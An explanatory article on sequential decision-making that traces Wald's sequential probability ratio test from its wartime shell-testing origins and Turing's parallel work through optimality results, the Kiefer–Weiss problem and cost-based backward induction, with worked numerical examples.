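# Sequential decision-making under uncertainty: from Wald's sequential analysis to staged resource allocation

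## What is sequential analysis, and where did it come from?

Sequential analysis is the branch of statistics for studies in which the results so far determine whether to stop or keep observing. Abraham Wald, a mathematician who had left Vienna for the United States in 1938, developed its general theory at Columbia University in 1943 for testing military equipment. Economists and planners later applied the same reasoning to decisions about releasing money in stages.

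Wald's work began with a problem from the US Navy. Milton Friedman, then a young economist at Columbia, later described a simplified version. The Navy fires two designs of shell, A and B, in pairs, and scores each pair 1 if A performs better and 0 if B does. It must decide how many pairs to fire and what to conclude from the results. The standard method at the time fixed both in advance. The Navy would fire 1,000 pairs, call A superior if it won more than 53 per cent of them, call B superior if A won fewer than 47 per cent, and otherwise favour neither. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, objected that such a test could be wasteful. He said an experienced ordnance officer watching the test might see after a few hundred pairs that the rest were unnecessary, because the new design was clearly worse than the old one or clearly better than anyone had hoped.

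### The shell test in miniature

In a simplified version of the Navy's problem, shell A beats shell B in each round with a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody knows which. Each possibility is a hypothesis, a statement about how the data arise. B is the better shell under the first hypothesis, and A is better under the second.

A hypothesis of this kind implies a probability distribution, which lists the possible results and the chance of each. If the first hypothesis is true and the Navy fires five rounds, A wins none with probability 0.08, one with probability 0.26, two with 0.35, three with 0.23, four with 0.08 and all five with 0.01. The expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability, which here is two wins.

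If the Navy fires all five rounds and chooses the shell that wins more of them, it is running a fixed-sample test, one whose number of observations is set before any data come in. Alpha is the chance that the test rejects the first hypothesis when it is true, and beta is the chance that it accepts the first hypothesis when the second is true. Here alpha is the chance that the worse shell wins three or more of the five rounds, which is 0.32, and beta is the same by symmetry. Firing 25 rounds instead of five lowers both to about 0.15. The Navy's band of 47 to 53 per cent reflects the same arithmetic on a larger scale. If the two shells were equally good, luck alone would put A's share outside that band in roughly one test in twenty.

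The usual measure of how strongly a run of results favours one hypothesis over another is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Each round that A wins multiplies the ratio in A's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each round that A loses divides it by 1.5. A win and a loss cancel, so the ratio depends only on A's lead, meaning its wins minus its losses. If A wins eight rounds out of ten, its lead is six and the ratio is 1.5 to the sixth power, about 11.4.

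A belief about which shell is better depends on both this likelihood ratio and the prior, which is what one believed before seeing the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the data (the posterior odds) equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who began with even odds now holds odds of 11.4 to 1 for A, a probability of 92 per cent. An officer who began by giving A one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, should hold odds of about 2.8 to 1 after the same ten rounds, a probability of 74 per cent.

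The last idea is the stopping rule, a rule fixed in advance for deciding, from the evidence so far, whether to stop or continue. "Fire five rounds" is a trivial stopping rule because it ignores the evidence. "Fire until one shell has three wins" is better. It always leads to the same verdict as firing all five rounds, because the remaining rounds cannot change the majority after a third win, so both error probabilities stay at 0.32. But the test now ends after three rounds with probability 0.28 and after four with probability 0.37, and it needs all five only about a third of the time. Its expected sample size, the average number of observations before it stops, is 4.07 instead of five, which saves the Navy almost a fifth of its ammunition.

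### How the question reached Wald

W. Allen Wallis started from a saving of this kind. He was director of research at the Statistical Research Group, which was housed at Columbia from 1942 and worked for a civilian wartime research agency. His 1980 memoir of the group reproduces a letter he wrote in 1950 about the origin of the idea, and the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes much of it. Wallis noticed that a test with the best possible properties at a fixed sample size becomes better still if the sample size may vary. It might then be worth designing a test for early stopping from the outset. Such a test would do worse than the classical one if both had to use exactly N observations, but "a good chance of terminating early" would more than make up for this.

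Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had proved that, for a given number of observations and a given alpha, no test has a smaller beta than one that rejects the first hypothesis when the likelihood ratio passes a set constant. Their proof compares only tests that use the same fixed number of observations, so it does not cover a test that uses fewer on some occasions and more on others.

Friedman joined the group in 1943, and he and Wallis made some progress on the trade-off between sample size and the power to detect a difference. Wallis recalled discussing it on a walk down Morningside Drive. Friedman thought the idea was quite possibly bigger than any other that either of them would have in their lifetime, and he was fairly confident that they could work it out themselves. Wallis suspected that the mathematics was beyond them. They decided to hand the idea over, knowing that they could not count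 on much credit. Getting permission to consult Wald took some effort, because his time was supposed to be too valuable to waste.

Wald was unenthusiastic at his first meeting with Wallis and Friedman. The next day he telephoned to say that the idea was logical and worth investigating, though he suspected that sequential tests would be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say that such tests did exist and were more powerful, and that he could tell them how to construct them. He had found the sequential probability ratio test, in which sampling continues until the likelihood ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold.

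This story rests on very few sources. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, calls Wallis's memoir practically the only source for how the group operated, and Wallis, one of the two people with a claim to the original idea, wrote his letter seven years after the events. Accounts also differ on small details, such as the officer's rank, which is Navy captain in Friedman's account and general in Conversable Economist's. A historical essay, *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, places the problem in quality control instead, where an inspector might test 1,000 shells from a lot of 50,000 and condemn the lot if five of them fail. Stopping at the fifth failure is harmless for the same reason as stopping at the third win above. But inspectors also felt entitled to stop before they reached the limit when failures were running very high or very low, and the Navy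 wanted to know whether this was legitimate and, if so, by what rule. Schuyler had only complained that a full test was wasteful, whereas these inspectors were already cutting tests short. In both versions, the military lacked a rule for when a test could safely end early.

### Forerunners and parallel work

Armitage, in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, traces sampling in stages to the double sampling that Harold Dodge and Harry Romig devised in 1929 for inspecting batches of factory goods. The inspector passes or rejects the batch if the first sample gives a clear result, and draws a second sample only if it doesn't. Walter Bartky extended this to many stages in his "multiple sampling" of 1943. Armitage considers Bartky's procedure very close to a special case of the theory that Wald was developing at the same time.

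In Britain, George Barnard was working on the converse problem. He took a sampling scheme as given and worked out its properties, whereas Wald looked for a scheme that would meet given requirements. Barnard also noticed that an inspection scheme closely resembles a game of chance, since the running score rises and falls like a gambler's money until it reaches one of two limits. Some seventeenth- and eighteenth-century solutions to gambling problems therefore apply directly. In the biographical article *Abraham Wald*, Freeman (2008), a former student of Wald's, acknowledges that Bartky and Barnard had the idea and part of the mathematics, but credits Wald with the first general formulation and solution.

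Alan Turing made a parallel discovery at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, but secrecy kept people on both sides of the Atlantic from discussing it. He scored evidence about German ciphers by adding up logarithms of likelihood ratios. I. J. Good was his main statistical assistant in 1941. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, dates these ideas to 1940 or 1941 and names Turing as one of the independent inventors of sequential analysis.

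Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which appeared in typeset form only in 2015, explains the method with everyday examples. In one, a man has died, and the question is whether he died of heart failure. One man in five does, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, so learning that he died in bed multiplies the odds by 8/3. Turing adds that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". Factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. Turing measured these logarithms in decibans, with ten decibans multiplying the odds by ten. The death in bed adds 4.3 decibans, the fact that the man's father died of heart failure adds 3.8, and the fact that his bedroom was on the ground floor adds 10. The prior odds contribute −6, so the total is 12.1 decibans,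 or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure. On this scale, each win for shell A in the example above adds 1.76 decibans, and each loss subtracts the same amount.

Another of Turing's examples shows how evidence can outweigh a very sceptical prior. Three messages in a new cipher all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. Turing put the prior chance that the cipher has a rule requiring this at 1 in 5,000,000, which he admitted was largely guesswork. Without such a rule, each message would show that pair by luck once in 676 times. Three matching messages therefore give a likelihood ratio of 676 cubed, about 309 million, which makes the odds roughly 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Turing then warned that the argument was partly fallacious, because it allowed for only two possibilities. The letters might instead be fixed for that day alone, or stand for some common pair in a simple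 substitution. The shell test has the same limitation, because the shells might be equally good and a test built around 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't allow for that.

In another paper, *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good describes how much of Wald's theory Turing had anticipated. Turing saw that one could accept a hypothesis when the running total reached one threshold and reject it when the total fell below another, and how to estimate in advance the number of trials this would take. He did not work out the mathematics of how the total wanders, a part of the theory that Wald took much further when he arrived at the method independently some years later. Turing was also working on a different problem, discriminating between hypotheses about a cipher rather than inspecting factory goods.

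Secrecy delayed publication of both lines of work. Wald's first full report appeared in September 1943 as a restricted document and stayed classified until after the war. Freeman, at one time the only student in Wald's course on the subject, learned its contents from Wald in person and knew it as the "green book". The Statistical Research Group followed it with a volume of applications, and according to Casselman thousands of wartime production facilities used the method, apparently with great success. The theory reached the open literature in June 1945 with Wald's seventy-page paper *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*; a US government catalogue lists a reprint of it with the note "No longer restricted". Wald's book *Sequential Analysis* came out in 1947. Turing's statistical work stayed secret until the 1970s, so the subject developed from Wald's work.

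### What a sequential procedure can leave open

In the shell test, every round is the same pair of shots, and the only decision is when to stop. Armitage's article mainly covers procedures of this type. They need prompt results. He points out that nobody can run a sequential test of a social policy whose effects take five years to appear.

A procedure can also leave open what to observe next. Over lunch, the Statistical Research Group amused itself with a puzzle that isolates this choice. One of twelve coins has the wrong weight, and the solver must find it and determine whether it is heavy or light in three weighings on a two-pan balance. The number of weighings is fixed, so the solver decides only which coins to weigh against which, given the earlier results. The solver first weighs four coins against four. If they balance, the odd coin is among the other four. If they do not, it is among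 the eight on the pans, and the next weighing has to rearrange those eight. In medicine, the corresponding choice is which of two drugs to give the next patient.

Finally, a procedure can leave open how much to commit at each step. Dodge and Romig allowed the size of the second sample to depend on the first, and in 1945 the statistician Charles Stein used this idea in a method for estimating an average to a required precision. The investigator uses the first sample to measure how variable the data are, and that measurement determines how large the second must be, if one is needed at all. In staged allocation, a planner faces the same choice when releasing a budget in instalments and deciding before each one whether to continue, change course or stop. But the planner's position is harder than the gunner's. A test round uses up a shell to provide information before the large decision of which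 design to adopt, whereas an instalment usually pays for part of the project as well as providing information, and that money may be gone if the project turns out to be a mistake.

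## How does Wald's test decide when to stop, and how much does it save?

The Navy can do better than firing until one shell has three wins. It can fire until one shell leads by two, and then choose the leader. If the shells split a pair of rounds, they are level again, so the test ends with the first pair in which one shell wins both rounds. The Navy chooses the worse shell with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31, after an average of 3.85 rounds. The first-to-three rule errs with probability 0.32 and takes an average of 4.07 rounds, so the new rule makes slightly fewer mistakes and takes fewer rounds.

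The gain comes from stopping at the same strength of evidence every time. A lead of two always means a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The first-to-three rule can end at 3–0, where the ratio is 3.4, or at 3–2, where it is only 1.5, so it sometimes collects more evidence than needed and sometimes stops with very little. Wald's test applies the lead-by-two idea to any kind of data.

### The rule and its thresholds

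Before taking any data, the investigator chooses alpha and beta and names two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one fixes the exact probability of every result. After each observation the investigator works out the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, with the second hypothesis on top, and adds it to a running total that starts at zero. A positive step favours the second hypothesis and a negative step favours the first. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) then has three possible actions:

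- If the total is at or above log((1 − beta)/alpha), stop and accept the second hypothesis.
- If the total is at or below log(beta/(1 − alpha)), stop and accept the first.
- Otherwise, take another observation.

The total is the same kind of score that Turing kept, but in natural logarithms instead of decibans. With both error rates set at 5 per cent, the thresholds are plus and minus log 19, or 2.94.

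The thresholds, an upper limit U and a lower limit L on the likelihood ratio, come from a short argument about probabilities. Every run of results that ends at the upper limit has a ratio of at least U, so it is at least U times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. The probabilities of all such runs sum to 1 − beta under the second hypothesis and to alpha under the first. So 1 − beta is at least U times alpha, which means U is at most (1 − beta)/alpha. The same argument for runs that end at the lower limit shows that beta is at most L times (1 − alpha), so L is at least beta/(1 − alpha).

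The argument assumes that every run eventually ends. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove this by showing that the probability of a run lasting beyond n observations shrinks at least geometrically as n grows.

Wald treated the two inequalities as equations. The equations are exact when the total always lands on a threshold, as in the shell test, where every step is the same size. In most problems, the last step carries the total past the threshold. Because of this overshoot, the test stops with a little more evidence than it needs, so the error rates are usually below their targets and the samples are somewhat larger than necessary.

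*Sequential Probability Ratio Tests* (Lehmann, 2012) shows that the approximation can raise either error rate only slightly above its target. The true alpha is never more than alpha/(1 − beta), which is 5.3 per cent when both targets are 5 per cent, and the sum of the two true error rates never exceeds the sum of the targets. The paper also gives exact figures for a test of a success rate of 0.05 against 0.17, with error targets of 5 and 10 per cent. Wald's thresholds give true error rates of 3.1 and 9.9 per cent, and average sample sizes of 31.4 and 30.0 for the two success rates. Thresholds found by trial and error raise the first error rate to 4.6 per cent and reduce the average sample sizes to 30.5 and 26.1. The fixed-sample test needs 57 observations, so even Wald's approximate thresholds save almost half on average.

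### A worked example

Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second, and both error rates are set at 5 per cent. Each success adds log(0.7/0.5), or 0.336, to the total, and each failure adds log(0.3/0.5), or −0.511. Failures count for more because they are the rarer event under the second hypothesis. The shortest runs that can end the test are nine successes, totalling 3.03, and six failures, totalling −3.06.

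Here is a less extreme run.

| Observation | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.336 |
| 2 | success | 0.673 |
| 3 | failure | 0.162 |
| 4 | success | 0.499 |
| 5 | success | 0.835 |
| 6 | success | 1.172 |
| 7 | failure | 0.661 |
| 8 | success | 0.997 |
| 9 | success | 1.334 |
| 10 | success | 1.670 |
| 11 | success | 2.007 |
| 12 | success | 2.343 |
| 13 | success | 2.680 |
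| 14 | success | 3.016 |

The total passes 2.94 at the fourteenth observation, so the investigator stops and accepts 0.7. As a check, the likelihood ratio for twelve successes and two failures is 1.4¹² × 0.6² = 20.4, which has a logarithm of 3.016 and slightly overshoots the threshold ratio of 19.

This run was short. The average length follows from Wald's identity: the expected total at stopping equals the expected number of steps times the expected size of a step. This is less obvious than it would be for a fixed number of steps, because the data determine when the test stops, and the last step always carries the total over a threshold. The MIT notes handle this by considering one step at a time. Whether the test takes a tenth observation depends only on the first nine, so the tenth step has its ordinary average size whenever it happens. Its contribution to the expected total is that average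 times the probability that the test reaches a tenth observation. Adding up these probabilities for all the steps gives the expected number of steps.

If the true success rate is 0.5, the expected step is half of 0.336 minus half of 0.511, or −0.0872. The total ends near −2.94 with probability 0.95 and near +2.94 with probability 0.05, so its expected value is about −2.65. Dividing one by the other gives an expected sample size of 30.4. If the true rate is 0.7, the expected step is 0.0823, the expected total is +2.65, and the expected sample size is 32.2. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Sequential probability ratio test*, gives the general formula. Under the first hypothesis the expected sample size is approximately

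[alpha × log((1 − beta)/alpha) + (1 − alpha) × log(beta/(1 − alpha))] ÷ (expected step under the first hypothesis).

Under the second hypothesis, the formula weights the upper threshold by 1 − beta instead of alpha and the lower threshold by beta instead of 1 − alpha, then divides by the expected step under that hypothesis.

The usual normal approximation gives a fixed sample size of ((1.645 × 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.458)/0.2)², or 62. Here 1.645 is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5 per cent of the time, 0.5 and 0.458 are the standard deviations of a single result under the two hypotheses, and 0.2 is the difference between the success rates. An investigator who takes 62 observations and accepts a success rate of 0.7 if there are 38 or more successes keeps both error rates close to 5 per cent. Wald's test achieves the same error rates with about half as many observations, whichever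 hypothesis is true.

These averages ignore overshoot, so real ones are a little higher. In *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, Stepanov and Novikov (2026) simulated 20,000 runs of each test they studied on normal data with a standard deviation of 1, testing a mean of 0 against a mean of 0.5. The formula gives 21.2 observations, but their runs of Wald's test averaged 24.2 and 24.4 under the two hypotheses. The extra observations also reduced the error rates, which were 3.8 per cent instead of 5. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 50 observations, so Wald's test still saves roughly half.

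### The saving in general

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, worked out how the saving depends on the error rates the investigator will accept. They studied Brownian motion, a continuous random path with a steady drift, which is the limit many tests approach when single observations carry little information. Because the path has no jumps, there is no overshoot. When the two error rates are equal, the average saving is 41 per cent at error rates of 20 per cent, 51 per cent at 5 per cent, 58 per cent at 1 per cent and 64 per cent at 0.1 per cent. They proved that it always lies between 36 and 75 per cent and rises steadily as the error rates shrink.

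The upper end of that range is unattainable in practice. A saving of 70 per cent requires an error probability of about 2 in 10 million, and 74 per cent requires about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. The size of the difference under test does not affect the percentage saved, because halving the difference quadruples the sample for both kinds of test.

When the two error rates differ, the saving depends on which hypothesis is true. With alpha at 5 per cent and beta at 20 per cent, the formulas of Doerks and colleagues give a saving of 57 per cent if the first hypothesis is true and 38 per cent if the second is. Doerks and colleagues also show that no minimum saving holds for every pair of error rates. When both rates are tiny but one is far smaller than the other, the average sample size under the hypothesis that takes longer to confirm can come arbitrarily close to the fixed sample size.

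### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that if a test of two simple hypotheses has both error probabilities no larger than the SPRT's, its expected sample size cannot be smaller than the SPRT's under either hypothesis. The theorem requires independent observations from the same distribution.

The MIT notes call this "unexpectedly strong", because one would expect to be able to finish sooner under one hypothesis by accepting slower runs under the other. The theorem rules out that trade-off at given error probabilities. An investigator who is fairly sure that the treatment is no better than 0.5 might accept slower runs at a rate of 0.7 in exchange for a quicker finish at 0.5, but could get the quicker finish only by tolerating more error.

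A bound that Wald found before the theorem helps to explain why. A verdict summarises the data, so it cannot separate the hypotheses better than the data do. If both error probabilities are 5 per cent, the data must therefore contain, on average, at least 2.65 units of log likelihood ratio in favour of the true hypothesis. Each observation supplies an average of 0.0872 units when the rate is 0.5 and 0.0823 when it is 0.7, so any test with these error probabilities must average at least 30.4 observations at a rate of 0.5 and 32.2 at 0.7. Each minimum depends only on the two error probabilities and on how informative one observation is, so taking more observations under one hypothesis does not lower the minimum under the other.

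A test without overshoot reaches both minimums, which proves the theorem for cases like the shell test. With overshoot, the SPRT slightly exceeds them, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) shows that the gap measures how widely the overshoot varies. Wald and Wolfowitz needed a different argument to cover cases with overshoot, one that assigns a penalty to each observation and each kind of mistake.

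Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, gave an elementary proof for a coin biased by the same known amount towards either heads or tails. They draw a grid with a cell for each possible count of heads and tails, and colour each cell to show whether the rule stops there and with which verdict. They then turn any colouring into the lead rule through small local changes. The initial adjustment may increase a weighted sum of errors and expected tosses, but by as little as they like, and none of the later changes increases it. Their result is slightly weaker than the 1948 theorem because it concerns the sum of the two errors and the sum of the two expected sample sizes.

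### Where the guarantee runs out

Observations in real data are often not independent. A machine that drifts out of adjustment, for instance, produces runs of similar faults. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the inequalities linking the thresholds to the errors still hold if the investigator can calculate the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence, but that the formulas for expected sample size do not. The theorem also fails. Its proof treats the running total as a sum of independent steps, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the work of the statistician Tze Leung Lai, explains that the argument breaks down when the total is no longer such a sum.

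Lai recovered an approximate version in 1981. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that the ratio of the SPRT's expected sample size to the smallest possible approaches one as the error probabilities go to zero, provided the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough to a fixed value. This is reassuring for tests with very small error probabilities, but offers little guarantee for a test at 5 per cent.

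Even with independent data, the theorem concerns the average number of observations, and a single run can be long because the rule sets no upper limit. In the simulations by Stepanov and Novikov, Wald's test averaged 24 observations when one of the hypotheses was true, but the longest of 20,000 runs took 177 observations under one hypothesis and 182 under the other. A laboratory that must book equipment or staff in advance may prefer a fixed sample of 50 observations to an average of 24.

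The more serious limit is that an investigator who tests 0.5 against 0.7 rarely believes that the rate is exactly one or the other. The investigator usually wants to know whether it is 0.5 or lower, or 0.7 or higher, and either answer will do for rates in between. Wald's test still controls the errors well here. Lehmann proves, for a broad class of problems that includes this one, that the chance of accepting the higher hypothesis never falls as the true rate rises. Keeping both errors at 5 per cent at the two named rates therefore keeps them at or below 5 per cent for all rates below 0.5 or above 0.7.

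The guarantee on sample size does not extend in the same way. If the true rate is about 0.603, successes and failures cancel on average, so the total reaches a threshold only through chance fluctuations. Wald's identity can't be used to find the expected sample size in this case because it reduces to zero equals zero. Under a companion identity, the expected square of the total equals the expected number of steps times the variance of a step. The squared threshold is 8.67 and the variance is 0.172, so the expected sample size is about 50, compared with 30 to 32 at the named rates.

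For normal data with a mean midway between the hypotheses, the same calculation gives the ratio of the average sample size of Wald's test to the fixed sample size as the square of log((1 − alpha)/alpha) divided by four times the square of the normal cut-off point. At 5 per cent errors this is 8.67/10.82, or 0.80. At 0.1 per cent it is 47.7/38.2, or 1.25, so the sequential test needs more observations on average than the fixed one. The two break even at errors of about 0.8 per cent. The reversal happens because smaller errors push the thresholds outwards. The running total has no drift in this case, so its expected time to reach a threshold grows with the square of the distance, while the fixed sample size grows roughly in proportion to the distance.

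The shell test has the same problem when the two shells are equally good. For error rates of about 0.5 per cent, the Navy would fire until one shell led by 13. With equally good shells, that takes 13 squared, or 169, rounds on average. For this case, Lehmann gives 170 for Wald's test and 160 for the fixed-sample test.

### The Kiefer–Weiss problem

In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss sought a different kind of optimal test, one that minimizes the largest expected sample size over all possible true values while keeping the required error rates at the two named values. Such a test needs somewhat more observations on average at the named values in order to limit the expected number at values between them.

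The problem turned out to be hard, and most work has addressed an easier version, which minimises the expected sample size at one fixed parameter value between the hypotheses. If the resulting test has its largest expected sample size at that value, it also solves the original problem, because any other test with the same error probabilities needs at least as many observations there on average, so its worst case can be no better.

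Gary Lorden proposed a practical answer in 1976, the 2-SPRT. It adds a third hypothesis between the original two and runs two tests side by side, each comparing the middle hypothesis with one of the originals. The investigator stops as soon as the evidence against either original hypothesis is strong enough, and accepts the other. In the treatment example, take 0.6 as the middle value. A success adds 0.18 to the evidence against 0.5 and subtracts 0.15 from the evidence against 0.7. A failure subtracts 0.22 from the evidence against 0.5 and adds 0.29 to the evidence against 0.7. Every observation adds more to one total than it subtracts from the other, so the two totals cannot both stay below their thresholds indefinitely. If each threshold is log 20, which guarantees error rates of at most 5 per cent, the test must end by the 141st observation.

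On a graph, Wald's two thresholds are parallel lines, while Lorden's converge until they meet. The longer Lorden's test has run, the less evidence it takes to end it.

Stepanov and Novikov compared Lorden's test with Wald's on their normal data, setting the thresholds so that both had errors of a little under 4 per cent. When the true value was midway between the hypotheses, Lorden's test averaged 37.1 observations and Wald's 42.4. When one of the hypotheses was true, Lorden's averaged 27.0 and Wald's 24.3. The largest difference was in the longest run, which was 384 observations with Wald's test and 77 with Lorden's. Lorden (1980), in *Structure of Sequential Tests Minimizing an Expected Sample Size*, reports that in the normal case he examined, his test came within 1 per cent of the smallest possible average number of observations at the middle value.

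Computers can now find exact solutions by working backwards from the last permitted observation to the first. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021) calculated them for a range of success rates in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem for sampling from a Bernoulli*. The figures below are for testing a success rate of 0.4 against 0.5 when the true rate is just under 0.45, which is about the worst case. The 99th percentile is the length that only one run in a hundred exceeds.

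| Each error | Fixed sample | Wald's test, average | Wald's test, 99th percentile | Kiefer–Weiss test, average | Kiefer–Weiss test, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 268 | 213 | 835 | 189 | 409 |
| 1% | 535 | 519 | 2,037 | 396 | 726 |
| 0.1% | 944 | 1,173 | 4,605 | 726 | 1,177 |

The Kiefer–Weiss test's average sample size is well below the fixed sample size in every row, including the last, where the average for Wald's test is above it. The 99th percentile of the Kiefer–Weiss test's sample size is still 25 to 53 per cent above the fixed size, but one run in a hundred of Wald's test takes more than three times the fixed size.

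The software that Stepanov and Novikov described in 2026 does calculations of this kind for success rates, normal data and two other common distributions. One of their examples, 0.3 against 0.5 with 5 per cent errors, is the treatment example with successes and failures swapped, so its numbers apply there too. Wald's standard thresholds give a worst average sample size of 56.9. Correcting them for overshoot, so that the errors are really 5 per cent, lowers this to 50.8, and switching to the best test they found lowers it by about as much again, to 45.0.

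Statisticians disagree about how much the middle region matters. Lorden argued that in typical problems a small expected sample there is more important than one at the named hypotheses. Novikov and colleagues answer that performance at the named hypotheses is what counts, because when the truth is midway, either verdict comes up about half the time and the test is "as useful as flipping a coin". Their observation can also support Lorden's view, since a result no better than a coin toss doesn't justify taking 4,605 observations. The choice depends on how likely the investigator thinks it is that the truth lies in the middle. Someone who expects a clear result does best with Wald's test, while someone testing a modest improvement on an existing product has good reason to give up some efficiency at the named hypotheses for a smaller expected sample in the middle.

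Another remedy is to replace Lorden's fixed middle value with an estimate from the data. Lai's 2001 review, *Sequential Analysis*, describes tests that update this estimate of the true value after every observation. The threshold starts high, while the estimate is poor, and falls as the estimate improves. In simulations, these tests did almost as well as a 2-SPRT built with knowledge of the true value, over a broad range of true values.

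All these tests assume that the data belong to a known family, such as independent trials with a constant success rate. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, removed that assumption and solved a problem that Fauss and Poor first posed in *Fading Boundaries* (2020). They look for the test that minimizes a weighted sum of errors while keeping the expected sample size under a fixed cap for every process that could generate the data, including those that match neither hypothesis.

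This demand is severe because some process could always produce the sequence of results that keeps a test running longest. A rule without randomness must therefore end every possible run within the cap. Stopping earlier only discards information, so the best such rule is the fixed-sample test. Sequential testing regains an advantage only if the investigator may randomise. For example, an investigator allowed an average of ten more observations can toss a fair coin, stop on heads, and on tails continue with an average of twenty. The expected number of further observations is still ten. The best test uses such randomisation to move observations from runs where they would add little to runs where they would help more, and Fauss and colleagues show that it can achieve smaller errors than a fixed-sample test under the same cap.

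## When is one more observation worth its cost?

Wald's test requires the investigator to choose alpha and beta, but the theory so far gives no basis for preferring 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If a wrong decision and an observation each have a known cost, the investigator can look for the rule with the lowest expected total cost, and that rule determines the error probabilities.

Suppose an engineer knows that one of two valves is faulty, with even odds on each. Replacing the wrong one costs 100. A test costs 4 and points to the faulty valve 80 per cent of the time, and the engineer can repeat it with independent results. Guessing costs 50 on average. Testing once and following the answer costs 24 on average, with 20 from mistakes and 4 for the test. A second test adds 4 but does not reduce the chance of a mistake, because it either repeats the first answer or produces a tie. Taking the majority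 result of three tests reduces the chance of a mistake to 10.4 per cent and the average total cost to 22.4. Five tests bring the total to 25.8, so if the number of tests is fixed in advance, three is best.

The engineer could instead test until one valve leads by two, the rule that worked well for the Navy's shells. The chance of a mistake is then 1 in 17, or 5.9 per cent, and the average number of tests is 2.94. The expected total is 5.88 for mistakes plus 11.76 for tests, or about 17.65, 21 per cent less than the best fixed plan. This rule makes about as few mistakes as a fixed plan of five tests but uses slightly fewer than three tests on average.

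### Working backwards

*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) treats the general form of the engineer's problem, in which the decision-maker at each stage either stops and takes one of several actions or pays for more evidence. It characterises the best rule under very general assumptions about the data and the cost of sampling, and gives explicit solutions for two actions when the observations are random draws and costs are linear.

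Backward induction solves a staged decision from the last stage to the first, assuming optimal choices at every later stage. Suppose the engineer may use at most three tests. After the third, the only remaining decision is which valve to replace. That determines the value of a third test, which in turn determines the value of a second. In the table, the lead is the number of results for one valve minus the number for the other, and the costs exclude money already spent.

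| Tests taken | Lead | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of testing again | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.88 | 9.88 | stop |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 24 | test |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 15.68 | test |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 19.68 | test |

In the third row, for example, the engineer has one result, and a second test has a 0.68 probability of agreeing with it. If it agrees, the lead is two and the engineer stops at an expected cost of 5.88. If it disagrees, which has probability 0.32, the engineer is in the position in the second row, where the expected cost is 24. Including the test's price of 4, the expected cost of testing again is 4 + 0.68 × 5.88 + 0.32 × 24 = 15.68.

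Raising the limit to five tests lowers the expected total from 19.68 to 18.30, and a limit of seven lowers it to 17.86. With no limit it is 17.65, which is the expected total under the lead-by-two rule. Richard Bellman later turned this kind of recursion into a general method for planning.

The table leaves out past spending because the engineer cannot recover it. *The sequential probability ratio test* notes that a good strategy will rarely spend more on observations than a mistake could cost, but that even after it has, the next observation may still be worth buying. If 24 tests have split evenly, which happens about once in a million cases, the engineer has spent 96 and knows no more than at the start. From there, continuing to test still costs 17.65, while guessing costs 50.

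The best lead depends on the price of a test. Pabbaraju and colleagues derived exact ranges for symmetrical problems like this one as part of their proof. For a loss of 100 and a test accuracy of 80 per cent, their formula gives the following ranges.

| Price of one test | Best rule | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| over 30 | guess | 50% |
| 7.3 to 30 | test once | 20% |
| 2.3 to 7.3 | stop at a lead of two | 5.9% |
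| 0.65 to 2.3 | stop at a lead of three | 1.5% |

An error rate near 5 per cent is therefore right for the engineer only because a test costs about 2 to 7 per cent of the loss from a mistake.

### Wald's wider theory

Until about 1940, most statistical theory assumed that an experiment had a single stage and was done to test a hypothesis or estimate a quantity. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) dropped both restrictions. It distinguishes the terminal decision, such as accepting or rejecting a batch of goods, from decisions about how to continue the experiment, and it covers what to observe as well as when to stop.

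In one of Wald's examples, an investigator compares the averages of two quantities, and single measurements of one have three times the standard deviation of the other. If measurements of both cost the same, it is best to measure the noisier quantity three times as often. Taking 30 measurements of it and 10 of the other estimates the difference with a fifth less variance than taking 20 of each. Wald also allowed for taking observations in batches, because waiting for each result before taking the next observation can take too long in fields such as agriculture.

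The theory also covers people who are unwilling to assign probabilities to the possible states. Wald treated their problem as a game against an opponent who picks the true state, and looked for the minimax rule, which has the smallest expected cost in the worst case. For the valves, the minimax rule is again the lead-by-two rule. It costs 17.65 on average whichever valve is faulty. Any other rule costs at least 17.65 when averaged over the two cases, so it costs at least that much in one of them.

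### What information is worth

The value of information is how much seeing evidence before deciding raises the expected payoff of the best decision, not counting the cost of the evidence. The engineer's first test is worth 30, because it cuts the expected loss from 50 to 20. A perfect test would be worth 50, so no programme of testing can be worth more.

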